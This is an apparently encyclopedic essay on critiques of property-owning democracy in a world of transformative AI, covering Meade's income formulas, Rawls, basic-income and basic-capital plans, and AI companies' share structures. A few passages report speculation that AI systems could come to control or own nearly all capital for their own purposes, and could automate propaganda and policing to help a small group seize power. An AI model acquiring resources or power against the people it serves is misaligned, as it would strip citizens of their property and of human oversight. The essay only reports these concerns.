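# Critiques of property-owning democracy for a world of transformative AI

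## Meade's proposal and its AI-era versions

A property-owning democracy is an economy in which nearly everyone owns a share of private productive property, such as companies, land and machinery. Its supporters want citizens to get a good part of their income from what they own, so that they do not depend on wages or welfare alone. The British economist James Meade developed the idea in 1964, partly in response to automation, and artificial intelligence has revived it. Transformative AI means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work, with effects at least as large as those of the industrial revolution. It could reduce wages to a small part of national income, with most of the rest going to whoever owns the machines. Politicians, economists and some AI companies have therefore proposed giving every citizen a stake in AI capital. Critics doubt that such ownership would last or would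 protect the people who hold it.

### What automation does to incomes

Meade (1964), in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, asked what people would do if an hour of work yielded an enormous amount but "practically the whole of the output" went to a handful of owners, while most workers became poorer relative to the owners, or even in absolute terms. He complained that most discussion of automation started from the wrong question, which was what people would do with their leisure once an hour or two of daily work could supply all their wants.

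Meade was worried because a wage both guides employers in how much labour to use and provides the income most people live on. To guide employers efficiently, the wage should equal labour's marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds. But the amount there is to share out depends on the average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers. Automation can raise the average product a great deal while the marginal product stands still or falls, because an automated plant produces far more with the same few attendants and has little use for another. Efficient wages then make up a shrinking share of output, and owners collect the rest as profit, interest and rent.

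Meade had recently studied Mauritius, whose economy was drifting this way for a different reason. It had a fast-growing population, little land, and sugar estates owned by a few rich families. In the extreme case, where one more worker would add nothing to output, the efficient wage is zero and the estate owners receive the whole national income. Meade thought automation might turn Britain into "a wealthy edition of Mauritius". A few people would own the automated industries, which would employ hardly anyone, and everybody else would compete for badly paid work as butlers, footmen and kitchen maids. He named this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise" and called it hideous, though he said it was only a possibility.

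How bad it gets depends on two things, the split of income between work and property and the spread of each among people. Meade put them into one formula:

i = p(1 − q) + lq

Here q is the labour share, the fraction of total income paid for work, and 1 − q is the capital share, the fraction that goes to owners of property. For any group, such as the 5% of people with the highest incomes, p is its fraction of all property income, l is its fraction of all earnings, and i is its fraction of all income. Meade estimated that in the United Kingdom in 1959 the richest 5% received 66% of property income but only 17% of earnings. With q at 85%, roughly where he thought it stood, they received 0.66 × 0.15 + 0.17 × 0.85, or about 24%, of all income. If automation lowered q to 75% and nothing else changed, their share would rise to 29%.

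His table stopped there. The last column below extends it to full automation, the limiting case in which production needs no human labour and wages fall to a negligible share of income.

| Group, by total income | Property income (p) | Earnings (l) | All income, q = 95% | q = 85% | q = 75% | q = 0 (extension of Meade's table) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 47% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% | 47% |
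| Richest 5% | 66% | 17% | 19% | 24% | 29% | 66% |
| Richest 10% | 73% | 27% | 29% | 34% | 38% | 73% |

The 66% is probably too low. It keeps the same people in the top group, and some of them were there because of high salaries. Once all income comes from property, the top 5% are the people with the most property income, and a separate estimate that Meade cited gave 5% of the population 92% of it. The extension also holds p fixed while q falls, as Meade did in moving from 85% to 75%. This simplifies the calculation but may not hold, since large and small fortunes can grow at different rates, which Meade covered in other equations. The arithmetic is still good enough to support his main point that as q approaches zero, l stops mattering and a government can change the distribution of income only by changing p.

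### Four responses

Meade compared four possible responses. In what he called a trade union state, unions or the law hold wages above their efficient level, so employers hire fewer people. Either a lucky minority keeps the protected jobs while everyone else competes for worse ones, or the minimum wage covers all jobs and many people are unemployed. A country could also ration work by cutting hours and keeping some people out of the labour market. Meade thought this rationing was less bad but still wasteful.

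The welfare state taxes the rich to top up the incomes of the poor. Meade thought this clearly better, because wages could fall as low as efficiency required without leaving anyone destitute. But in a heavily automated economy, a welfare state would need very steep income taxes, which discourage people from working, saving and taking risks. It would also leave the distribution of property roughly unchanged.

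To describe a property-owning democracy, Meade asked his audience to imagine that a magic wand had divided all private property equally. Each citizen would receive a large part of their income from property, mostly through investment trusts and insurance companies that pooled small holdings and spread the risk. Paid work would become more a matter of choice. Unpleasant jobs would have to pay very well, and someone who preferred to paint or act could live modestly on their dividends. A socialist state would achieve the same division of income by owning the property itself and paying every citizen an equal "social dividend" out of the profits.

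If only the distribution of income mattered, steep taxes and generous benefits could in principle be enough. Meade went further because he thought property gives its owner bargaining strength, security and independence that an income of the same size does not. Someone with savings can turn down a bad job or wait for a better one, and "can snap his fingers at those on whom he must rely". A person without property has to keep qualifying for an income from an employer or a public office. Meade explicitly counted the public authorities among those against whom property protects people. Even a generous benefit does not give that protection if an official can withdraw it.

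The argument for property-owning democracy depends more on independence under full automation than it did in 1964. Much of the case against high income taxes was that they discourage work. That objection disappears where production needs no human work, though taxes can still discourage saving and investment. Independence is then the main difference between a property-owning democracy and a very generous welfare state. If widespread ownership did not provide it, there would be much less reason to prefer shares to a monthly payment.

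Meade recommended a mix of private and social ownership after considering the drawbacks of each. Under social ownership, profits go straight to the state, which can pay a dividend or invest with lower taxes than it would otherwise need. On that reasoning alone, the state should own everything. Private property makes people secure, and on that reasoning alone, the state could issue each citizen £1,000,000 of government debt and tax everyone to pay the interest. Everyone would be a millionaire with an unchanged income, but the tax rate would approach 100% and nobody would bother to work. Each further step towards private ownership weakens incentives more and adds less security than the last, so the best point lies somewhere between the extremes. Meade admitted that he could not say where, and that he was not sure he could even define it rigorously. He had a "hunch" that Britain should move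 towards more social ownership while spreading the remaining private property far more evenly, chiefly by taxing large inheritances. He meant both changes mostly to supplement the welfare state, not to replace it.

As Stuart White recounts in openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*, Meade's later ideal was a fund that owned half of the nation's assets, without running the companies itself, and paid the return to everyone as a social dividend. In 1985 a working group of Britain's Social Democratic Party, which Meade advised, proposed building such a fund by making companies issue it new shares every year, for example 1.5 for every 100 existing shares.

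### Rawls and the welfare state

The term "property-owning democracy" is older than Meade's version of the idea. Tomé (2025), in *O que é democracia de cidadãos-proprietários?*, traces it to Noel Skelton, a Conservative member of parliament who coined it in 1923 to offer workers an alternative to socialism. Thinkers in the Labour Party later adopted the idea and made it egalitarian. John Rawls, author of *A Theory of Justice*, gave it its place in philosophy and credited Meade as his source.

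Rawls held that a just society must satisfy two principles. First, all citizens have the same basic liberties, and the political liberties must have "fair value", so that wealth does not decide who has influence. Second, social and economic inequalities are acceptable only under fair equality of opportunity and only if they benefit the worst off. Many readers took this for a defence of the welfare state. In his late work Rawls rejected that reading and argued that "welfare-state capitalism", which leaves ownership concentrated and pays benefits afterwards, violates both principles. It may guarantee a decent minimum, but "control of the economy and much of political life rests in few hands". A property-owning democracy spreads capital and skills before people enter the market, so that less inequality needs correcting later.

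Martin O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy* (2009), gives an example of why the timing matters. If a small elite made every decision about investment and production, taxes and transfers could make its income equal to everyone else's, but it would still decide what jobs exist and how the economy develops. Only a change in who controls capital would alter that. O'Neill finds Rawls less convincing on equality of opportunity, where inheritance taxes and good public schools might be enough without spreading capital more widely. The argument from power is therefore stronger, but it also requires much more than paying citizens dividends. O'Neill describes citizens who control substantial and broadly equal amounts of productive capital.

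Rawls also simplified Meade's ideas. He presented property-owning democracy and "liberal socialism", in which society owns the means of production, as alternatives that a country must choose between. O'Neill (2022), in *Social Justice and Economic Systems*, calls this a distortion because Meade wanted both, alongside the welfare state. In an earlier article, Meade had described the "mixed" citizen, who is both a worker and an owner. Full automation would eliminate this citizen's work, and with it the wage that could support a small owner through a bad year in the markets.

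### The versions proposed for AI

Current plans fall into three families, which match three of Meade's four responses fairly closely. Trammell and Ho's *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) sorts them by how much control over capital they give citizens.

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, which makes it a descendant of the welfare state. Trammell and Ho list the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the investor Vinod Khosla and the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton among its supporters. UBI gives citizens the least control over capital, because they can influence it only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate companies.

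A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns can pay for dividends to citizens, as in Alaska, or for public services, as in Norway. It resembles Meade's social ownership. The state can vote as a shareholder, and it keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the American senator Bernie Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal, a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. It would give the federal government votes and equal representation on the companies' boards. Sanders introduced a bill for the tax in June 2026, and The Next Web (2026) judged that it went far beyond anything the White House or the AI companies had suggested.

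AI companies have proposed public funds too. The policy ideas in OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) include a "Public Wealth Fund" with a stake for every citizen, as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. According to Sanders, Anthropic has also suggested national funds with stakes in AI. However, Anthropic wholly owns the fund it has begun to set up, so citizens would at most be its beneficiaries. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to this fund, subject to stockholder approval. The fund might donate to charities or pay money to particular groups of people.

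Universal basic capital (UBC) is a grant of capital assets, such as company shares, to every citizen. It is the proposal closest to property-owning democracy. Trammell and Ho rank it above a state fund for the control it gives citizens, since people can vote their own shares. They add that this depends on the details, because shares can come without votes, and a state fund that used its votes aggressively might achieve more than millions of scattered owners. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told officials to study the model, Gizmodo reported. A plan in Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around* combines UBC with a state fund, much as Meade might have done. Large listed companies would hand over shares worth 2% of their value each year, and every adult who votes in elections would get an account that tracks the stock market, with a minimum holding period of 20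 years.

Existing and proposed stakes are small next to the wages they might one day have to replace. Musk promised in October 2026 to give every American child one share in SpaceX. Diamandis, who is enthusiastic about such gifts, put the price of that share at $146 in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (2026). He also reports that Sanders expects his fund to hold about $7 trillion and to pay each American a little over $1,000 a year at first. Paying that to some 342 million people would take about 2% of the $15.7 trillion that Americans earned in pay and benefits in 2025. Sanders expects the fund to grow with the AI companies, but it would have to grow enormously before anyone could live on the payments.

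Critics raise three objections to the plans besides their size. First, property may not stay widely spread once wages vanish, because small owners can no longer save from their pay while large fortunes keep growing. Second, shares may give citizens little say over AI companies, and new share issues or a bad initial price can reduce what the holders get. Third, a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour may stop protecting their property, a danger the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the "intelligence curse".

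## What economic models say once wages disappear

Meade imagined a magic wand that would divide all property equally on a single occasion. Whether ownership stays equal depends on how fast small and large holdings grow afterwards. Meade's equation for this growth assumes that people still earn wages. In his account, automation reduced labour's share of income without eliminating it, and wages were the main thing that kept small owners from falling behind.

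### Earnings as an equaliser

Meade wrote the yearly growth rate of a person's property as

k = S(E + VK)/K

K is the value of the property and V its rate of return, so VK is the income from it. E is what the person earns, and S is the fraction of total income they save. Suppose two people each earn £30,000, save 10% of their income and get a 5% return. If one owns £10,000 and the other £1 million, the first holding grows by 30.5% a year and the second by 0.8%. The small owner catches up because savings from wages are much larger relative to a small holding. Meade thought this was perhaps the basic reason why wealth never becomes infinitely unequal.

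The other terms help small owners less. In the Britain of Meade's day, large fortunes earned better returns, presumably because their owners had better advice and could take and spread risks more easily. Saving could favor either large or small owners, because rich people can afford to save more but feel less need to. Meade also thought that family inheritance helps limit large fortunes, because exceptionally high earners tend to have children who earn less than they did and therefore add less to what they inherit.

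Without wages, this check on inequality disappears and the formula becomes k = SV. Both holdings in the example then grow by 0.5% a year, so one remains a hundred times the size of the other. If the millionaire instead saves 40% of income and earns a return of 8%, the larger holding grows by 3.2% a year and is more than 370 times the size of the smaller after fifty years.

### A threshold for small owners

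Even k = SV overstates how well small owners would do, because it assumes that everyone can save. In an appendix, Meade added a subsistence income, Ȳ, out of which nobody saves, and a coefficient, θ, for how much owning property discourages further saving. As long as wages grow faster than SV − θ, each person's property tends towards a fixed multiple of their earnings. Two people with the same saving habits and investment opportunities then end up with property in proportion to their earning power, however unequally they started. Meade thought this condition very likely to hold if wages kept a fairly constant share of national income.

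Without the wage term, his equation for the yearly change in a person's property becomes

dK/dt = (SV − θ)K − SȲ

If SV is greater than θ, there is one size of holding that neither grows nor shrinks:

K* = SȲ/(SV − θ)

Holdings below K* shrink and holdings above it grow. Meade did not work out this case, so the figures that follow are calculated from his equation. They use S = 0.5 and V = 10%, which he gave as an illustration in a note, together with θ = 0.02 and a subsistence income of 10,000 a year. K* is then about 167,000. A holding of 100,000 runs out after about 30 years. By then, a holding of 200,000 has grown to 250,000, and one of 1 million to 2.25 million.

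So an equal grant of capital would have to be large for people to live on it without using it up. The amount depends heavily on the rate of return, which the calculation holds constant. K* falls to 62,500 at a 20% return and rises to 1 million at 5%, while at 4% every holding shrinks. Meade warned that returns stay constant only if everyone's savings add up to the right total, and a whole population running down its capital would surely change the rate of return.

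The calculation also leaves out taxes and transfers. A UBI equal to Ȳ would remove the threshold, since people could live on the payment and leave their capital alone. The threshold is therefore mainly a problem for plans that expect citizens to live on their shares. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggest that a state might have to use a cruder remedy and limit how fast people may spend, because a family that used up its assets could hardly ever recover.

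### Meade's programme without wages

Meade ended with six policies. Two of them lose most of their purpose under full automation, and another loses about half.

His fifth point was to equalise children's chances through education, which would equalise what they later earned and saved. Schooling has other uses, as he acknowledged, but it cannot spread property once nobody is paid for skill. The fourth point was to make it easier to build up small holdings. It included profit-sharing, which would end when there were no employees, and helping tenants buy their council houses by instalments, which they would have paid out of wages. Investment trusts would remain useful and could matter more than before, because pooling is one of the few ways for small owners to get the returns of large ones. Trammell and Ho suggest that a sovereign wealth fund could do this pooling most cheaply if the best investments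 stay closed to small investors.

The sixth point was eugenic, and Meade used the word. He wanted people with low earning capacity to have relatively fewer children. He proposed free access to contraception for everyone and heavier taxes on high earners without children than on those with them. He ruled out compulsion, but the policy still graded people by what they could earn. Its rationale depends on differences in earning capacity, so it would not hold even on its own terms where nobody earns a wage.

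That leaves taxes and public ownership as almost the only ways to equalise property. Meade's first two points would replace death duties with a progressive tax on everything a person receives over a lifetime in gifts and inheritance. He also considered a tax that rose with how much the heir already owned. On the scale he drew up for it, an heir with nothing would pay £49,000 on a legacy of £100,000, while an heir who already had £100,000 would pay £89,000. This tax would equalise more, but it would penalise heirs who had built up property by their own efforts. That objection is much weaker under full automation, when saving is the only such effort left.

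His third point was a yearly tax on wealth, which the state would use to pay off the national debt or buy income-earning assets. He preferred this to a single large levy. People would stop accumulating capital unless they believed the levy would never be repeated, and they would believe that only if the first levy was so big that the state needed no second. A levy of that size would be very hard to administer and to pass. The one-time tax that Sanders has proposed faces the same dilemma.

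### Which capital earns the income

Equal shares protect people only if they are shares in whatever ends up earning the income. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that this will be hardware. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and instructions, which come from human minds or AI software. The two are complements, meaning that a lot of one is of little use without more of the other, so most of the income goes to whichever is scarcer.

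As long as some essential tasks need a person, human thought is scarce and wages keep a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all of those tasks, people can copy the software onto every suitable machine, and machines become the bottleneck. The share of income going to compute, robots and other physical capital then approaches 100%. The shares going to human work and AI software approach zero, though software owners may do extremely well for a while first.

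The result for software is less secure than the one for wages. It requires software to keep getting more abundant relative to hardware. But Growiec and colleagues assume that hardware and instructions grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case their own formulas give software a constant share. They also assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, but a company with a monopoly on the best model could charge more. A citizen's portfolio would be safer if it held both software and hardware assets.

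If they are right about software, a tax on the use of AI models would raise less and less relative to the economy. That leaves UBC and a capital tax that pays for a UBI as the two policies that could permanently reduce inequality. Both narrow the income gap. In the extreme, dividing all capital equally would produce the same incomes as taxing its returns at 100% and paying everyone an equal share. But only UBC changes who owns the capital. Under the tax, a few people still own it and have reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than profits.

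Growiec and colleagues require that people be unable to transfer or accumulate their UBC holdings, because otherwise the effect on inequality would collapse. One reason, which follows from the K* calculation, is that people who cannot live on their dividends will sell. A ban on sales would presumably also have to cover borrowing against the shares, just as American law already prevents people from borrowing against their social security payments.

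Barring people from selling their capital weakens the case for a property-owning democracy. In Meade's account, an owner could defy an employer or an official because he could live on his capital for a time. People who may not sell their capital cannot do this, and have only the dividend and perhaps a vote. Such a holding gives them more independence than a UBI only if it is harder for a government to take away.

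### When the owners live abroad

Foreigners might own much of the capital, or AI systems might come to control it for their own purposes. Growiec and colleagues point out that the two cases look the same in a country's inequality figures. In both, none of the profits go to the country's citizens, so incomes at home become smaller and more equal. If AI systems ended up with nearly everything, people might own fairly equal shares of the little that was left.

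*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) compares a country that owns the AI, such as the United States, with one that pays foreigners to use it, such as the United Kingdom. The model has many households with persistently different returns on wealth, and the rich can avoid taxes or move wealth offshore. Without redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything), settled at about 0.63. Taxes on wealth lowered it to about 0.15. An income tax that funded a universal basic income left it close to where it started, which supports distinguishing policies that change incomes from those that change ownership.

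For a country that imports its AI, the problem is instead foreign ownership of capital. In the simulation, AI companies collect a licence fee worth about an eighth of national output, and the money goes abroad. The foreign owners use part of it to buy the country's capital, until they hold about 70%. If the fee takes a growing share of output as automation proceeds, they end up with almost all the capital. A wealth tax on residents cannot reach these owners, but Wossnig finds that they can be reached by a tax on AI revenue earned in the country or on the fee as it crosses the border.

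These results depend on the set-up more than the precise percentages suggest. Wossnig fixes the size of the fee in the main runs, values shares at book value and presents the results as a ranking of policies, not a forecast. The fee is also income from AI software, and the share of such income tends to zero in the model of Growiec and colleagues. The two models differ in how long the owners of AI software can charge more than it costs to supply. If they can do so for long, an importing country that gives its citizens shares only in domestic companies would be dividing up a shrinking part of its economy.

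Meade saw an early form of this difficulty. He worried that able and enterprising people would leave a country that held down the largest fortunes. He wanted liberal countries to keep their reforms broadly in step because he feared the alternative was "illiberal national controls over international movements". Under full automation, losing talented people matters less, but capital can leave more easily because a robot factory needs no skilled workforce nearby. Trammell and Patel add that fast growth speeds up the move. If an investor starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes, that country takes most of a decade to hold twice as much of the capital as the other at a 5% return, but at most a year at 100%.

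### Frozen ranks or growing gaps

Rudolf Laine, who later co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, argued in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, published as L Rudolf L (2024), that full automation would freeze the distribution of wealth. His main concern was that society would lose its reasons to care about people, and inequality was a lesser one. Scott Alexander set out the argument about wealth in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could rise by talent or effort. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate, and the children of people who owned nothing at the transition would stay at the bottom.

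In Meade's terms, this is k = SV with the same saving rate (S) and rate of return (V) for everybody. Equal advice might equalise V, at least among people who can buy the same investments, but it would not affect S. A reader of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* objected that people differ in how much they care about the future, so patient people would gradually gain on the rest. Wealth rankings would then change, but anyone who had to spend all their income would not move up.

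Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow for the same reason. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and get higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when machines needed workers. Each additional machine per worker was less useful than the last, so as the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. That correction stops when machines no longer need workers.

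Inequality would already be extreme at the start. The Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Poorer households have much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest that even with equal saving and equal returns, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63. They doubt that returns would be equal, because the fastest-growing companies increasingly stay private and admit only large investors. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

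They conclude that a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital is essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They later qualified this, saying that a consumption tax could equalise how much people can spend, but that a flat one would not stop ownership from concentrating if large investors kept earning higher returns.

Alexander is more hopeful about taxes. On Astral Codex Ten, he rates it as fairly likely that voters would resent "immortal unemployed plutocrats" enough to tax the return on capital below the economy's growth rate, which would eventually make everyone equal. Meade's equation partly supports this. Suppose a 40% tax on returns pays for equal payments to everyone. With the earlier numbers, a large fortune grows by about 1% a year and the average holding by up to 3%, so large fortunes shrink relative to the average. But if a rich person saves 90%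 of income instead of half, their fortune still grows by 3.4% a year, faster than the average. A flat tax therefore works only if the rich do not save much more or invest much better than others. Trammell and Patel's case for a progressive tax assumes that the rich do both.

The other replies in Astral Codex Ten are more speculative. Large families could split up fortunes, although some of the rich would have few children. Very high returns could also make birth date matter more than class. If capital grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved half of a $50,000 UBI would have $25 million a year later. People who had been collecting payments for centuries would be far richer than anyone born later.

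Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, questions whether wages would vanish at all. He expects people to keep preferring human company and things made by humans even when AI can do every job, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. An example in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* shows how even a mild preference for human services could greatly raise labour's share of income. The people in the example can live well without human services but always get a little extra enjoyment from them, and they soon have all the machine-made goods they want. With one unit of labour available, the example's formula implies that labour's share rises from 9% to 99% as machine-made goods increase from one unit to ten. The essay still considers it likely that typical wages will fall to a small fraction of their present share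 of the economy. Wages would also have to reach most people to restore Meade's equalising force, so high pay for a few admired performers would not be enough.

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson also finds it odd to imagine that AI with such powers would remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. A reader who replied to Trammell and Patel thinks AI systems would end up owning nearly all the capital even if the law did not change. Rapid technical change creates new kinds of capital that existing funds do not hold, and AI systems would know about them first. Citizens given equal stakes in a broad index fund could then keep all their shares and still see their part of the world's wealth fall towards zero.

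## What shareholders in AI companies own and control

A share usually combines two kinds of rights. Cash-flow rights are the owner's claim on a company's profits and on the proceeds if it is sold. Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, mainly by choosing its board of directors. A company can sell cash-flow rights without control rights, so a plan that gives every citizen AI shares may give them no say over AI.

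Meade made a similar distinction when he measured public ownership. His first measure was K_s/K, where K is the value of all the land, buildings, machinery and stocks of goods in the country and K_s is the part that the state manages. For the United Kingdom he put K_s at £21 billion and K at £50 billion, which makes 42%. His second measure, (K_s − D)/K, subtracts the national debt, D, because private lenders collect the interest on it. The debt was £28 billion, so the result was −14%. Meade concluded that Britain was "semi-Socialist" in its management of property and "anti-Socialist" in its ownership. He worked with the second measure because he cared more about who received the income from property than about who had immediate control of it.

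That was reasonable for coal mines and railways. The managers of a railway could run it badly, but they could not use it to change who received the nation's income. Transformative AI would do nearly all work, including much of the work now needed to enforce owners' claims. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) warns that AI could automate propaganda, policing and military force, which could help a small group seize power. If so, the people who direct the AI could also decide whether shareholders get paid.

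### Who elects the boards

Anthropic separates voting rights from rights to profits almost completely. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the company listed on Nasdaq in November, describes five classes of share. One belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, and lets it elect a majority of the board, currently four of seven directors according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The trustees choose their own successors. Another special share, held jointly by the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither this share nor the trust's gives any claim on profits.

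The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each but together never carry more than 49.9% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. The founders could give away 98% of their own Class A shares and keep their voting majority. That majority lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in the arrangement for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says there is some check on the trust because the founders and employees can together overrule it.

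Even large investors can lack voting power. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, both in Class N shares, which have no vote on general matters. The shares that Anthropic put into its public benefit fund are also Class N.

Musk controls xAI through its parent company, SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public's shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Class B holders alone also elect a majority of the board, and Musk holds enough of both classes to decide every shareholder vote. The single share he has promised to each American child would not change this. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is controlling shareholder, chair and chief executive. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal, 2024) calls this perhaps the most extreme case among the large AI developers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has ordinary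 shares with one vote, founders' shares with ten and a third class with none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes.

OpenAI has no public shareholders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, although *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts its stake in the company at only 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

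Citizens who want only an income might not mind lacking votes. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. The founders' extra votes need not have caused the better returns, because founders of the most promising companies may be the ones who can insist on keeping control. But there is no sign in these figures that investors with fewer votes usually earn less.

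### What an ordinary share does not reach

More votes would give shareholders only limited additional control, because they elect directors and leave managers to run the company. Furendal observes that ownership of a listed company can be widely dispersed, and in a sense collective, while its executives hold the real control.

Anthropic, for example, has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on chips, data centres and related infrastructure. Its managers decide how much of that computing power goes to research and how much to customers. Some suppliers also have contractual power over the company that ordinary shareholders lack. Their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release money and what happens if it does not pay the rent. Zinner adds that these rights alone do not show that any supplier has used them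 to pressure Anthropic.

Shareholders also have no special right to use or copy a company's AI model. The company owns the model and can license it on its own terms, so a citizen with shares would have to subscribe like everyone else. Shares also give no special right to set the rules for how the model behaves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that buying Anthropic's shares would leave decisions about safety, access and acceptable uses largely with the people who already make them. This may be better than giving the stock market control, since it can protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others and the company's stated mission.

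Even the claim on profits may produce no cash for a long time. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to pay no dividends. This is common for a growing company and does no harm to investors who can sell a few shares when they need money. But under the version of universal basic capital that Growiec and colleagues favour, citizens could not sell their shares, so a person without wages could own a valuable holding and have nothing to live on.

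### Dilution

Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage of a company when it issues new shares to others. If a company with 100 shares issues 25 more, someone who holds 10 shares goes from owning 10% to 8%. After four rounds that each increase the number of shares by 25%, the stake is 10%/1.25⁴, or about 4.1%. If each share has one vote, the holder's voting power shrinks by the same proportion.

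Issuing new shares does not necessarily make existing shareholders poorer. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each worth 1, and sells 25 new ones at that price. It then has assets of 125 and 125 shares, so each is still worth 1. If it sells the new shares at half price, it has assets of 112.5, and each share is worth 0.90. The buyers have paid 12.5 for shares worth 22.5, so they gain 10 and the old shareholders lose 10.

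Anthropic's listing shows that issuing shares can reduce existing holders' percentage stakes much more than the value of their holdings. In November 2026 Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion new shares at $83 each, including 313 million non-voting shares sold privately to Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies (Anthropic 2026). Lichtenberg's figures imply that it had roughly 17 billion shares beforehand, so a 10% stake would have fallen to about 9.2%. The shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading. If that was their true value, the company sold the new shares slightly too cheaply, and existing holders lost about half of one percent of the value of their shares.

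Over a longer period, growth in a company's value can outweigh dilution. Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion (Anthropic 2025), and in May 2026 it raised another $65 billion at $965 billion. Counting only those two rounds and the listing, an investor who started with 10% would now have about 8%, but the holding would be worth about seven times as much. A citizens' fund in that position would have made a large financial gain but lost a fifth of whatever voting power it had.

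Shareholders can be protected against dilution, but somebody has to pay for it. They can have the right to buy enough of each new share issue to keep their percentage of the company. A fund would have had to spend almost $12 billion to keep 10% of Anthropic through the listing, and citizens living on their dividends could rarely afford their part of such a sum. A company could instead promise the fund free shares whenever it issued new ones. That would shift the dilution onto other investors, who would pay less for their shares, making it more expensive for the company to raise money. A state could also ask for a share like that of Anthropic's founders, with a fixed percentage of the votes. This would protect control without costing any money, but it would give citizens no income.

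### What a state should pay

A government that wants to buy AI shares for its citizens has to decide what they are worth. Prices in private funding rounds are a poor guide. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Investors in that round bought less than 1% of the company, and the valuation is calculated by applying the price they paid to all the other shares. Investors in private rounds often get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as being paid first if the company is sold. People who think the price is too high mostly have no way to bet against it.

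A stock market listing makes it easier to buy into an AI company, but a large stake is still very expensive. SpaceX listed at $135 a share, which valued the company at more than twice the $780 billion that the research firm Morningstar thought it was worth, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Anthropic estimated on 17 November that its shares would sell for between $70 and $78. Half of Anthropic would have cost about $640 billion at the bottom of that range and over $800 billion at the market price three days later. Trying to buy that many shares would have driven the price up further.

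AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Earlier prices were not necessarily wrong, since investors may have learned something new, but the fall shows how much a buyer's return can depend on the month of purchase. If a government borrows $100 billion to buy shares, K_s and D rise by the same amount, so by Meade's second measure the public owns no more than before. If the shares then lose a quarter of their value, the public is $25 billion poorer.

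A transfer without payment, such as the tax payable in shares that Sanders proposes, avoids this risk. The government takes half the shares and gets half of whatever the company turns out to be worth, so it does not need to know the price. Existing owners, including pension savers, bear the cost, because if a company gives the state one new share for every old one, each old share loses half its value. The government would still need a valuation to decide when to sell or how much to pay out, and later share issues could dilute its half as they would any other holding.

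The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood offer a reason to spread shares widely even though nobody can price them well. Citizens who have both jobs and shares have some protection however AI develops. If AI replaces most workers, wages collapse but profits should be very high, and if it disappoints, the shares do badly but people keep their jobs. This is a strong argument for distributing shares early, while most people still have wages to fall back on. The protection works only if citizens hold the right assets, which may be hardware more than software, and if somebody honours their claims when the shares become valuable.

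### Whether owners would stay in charge

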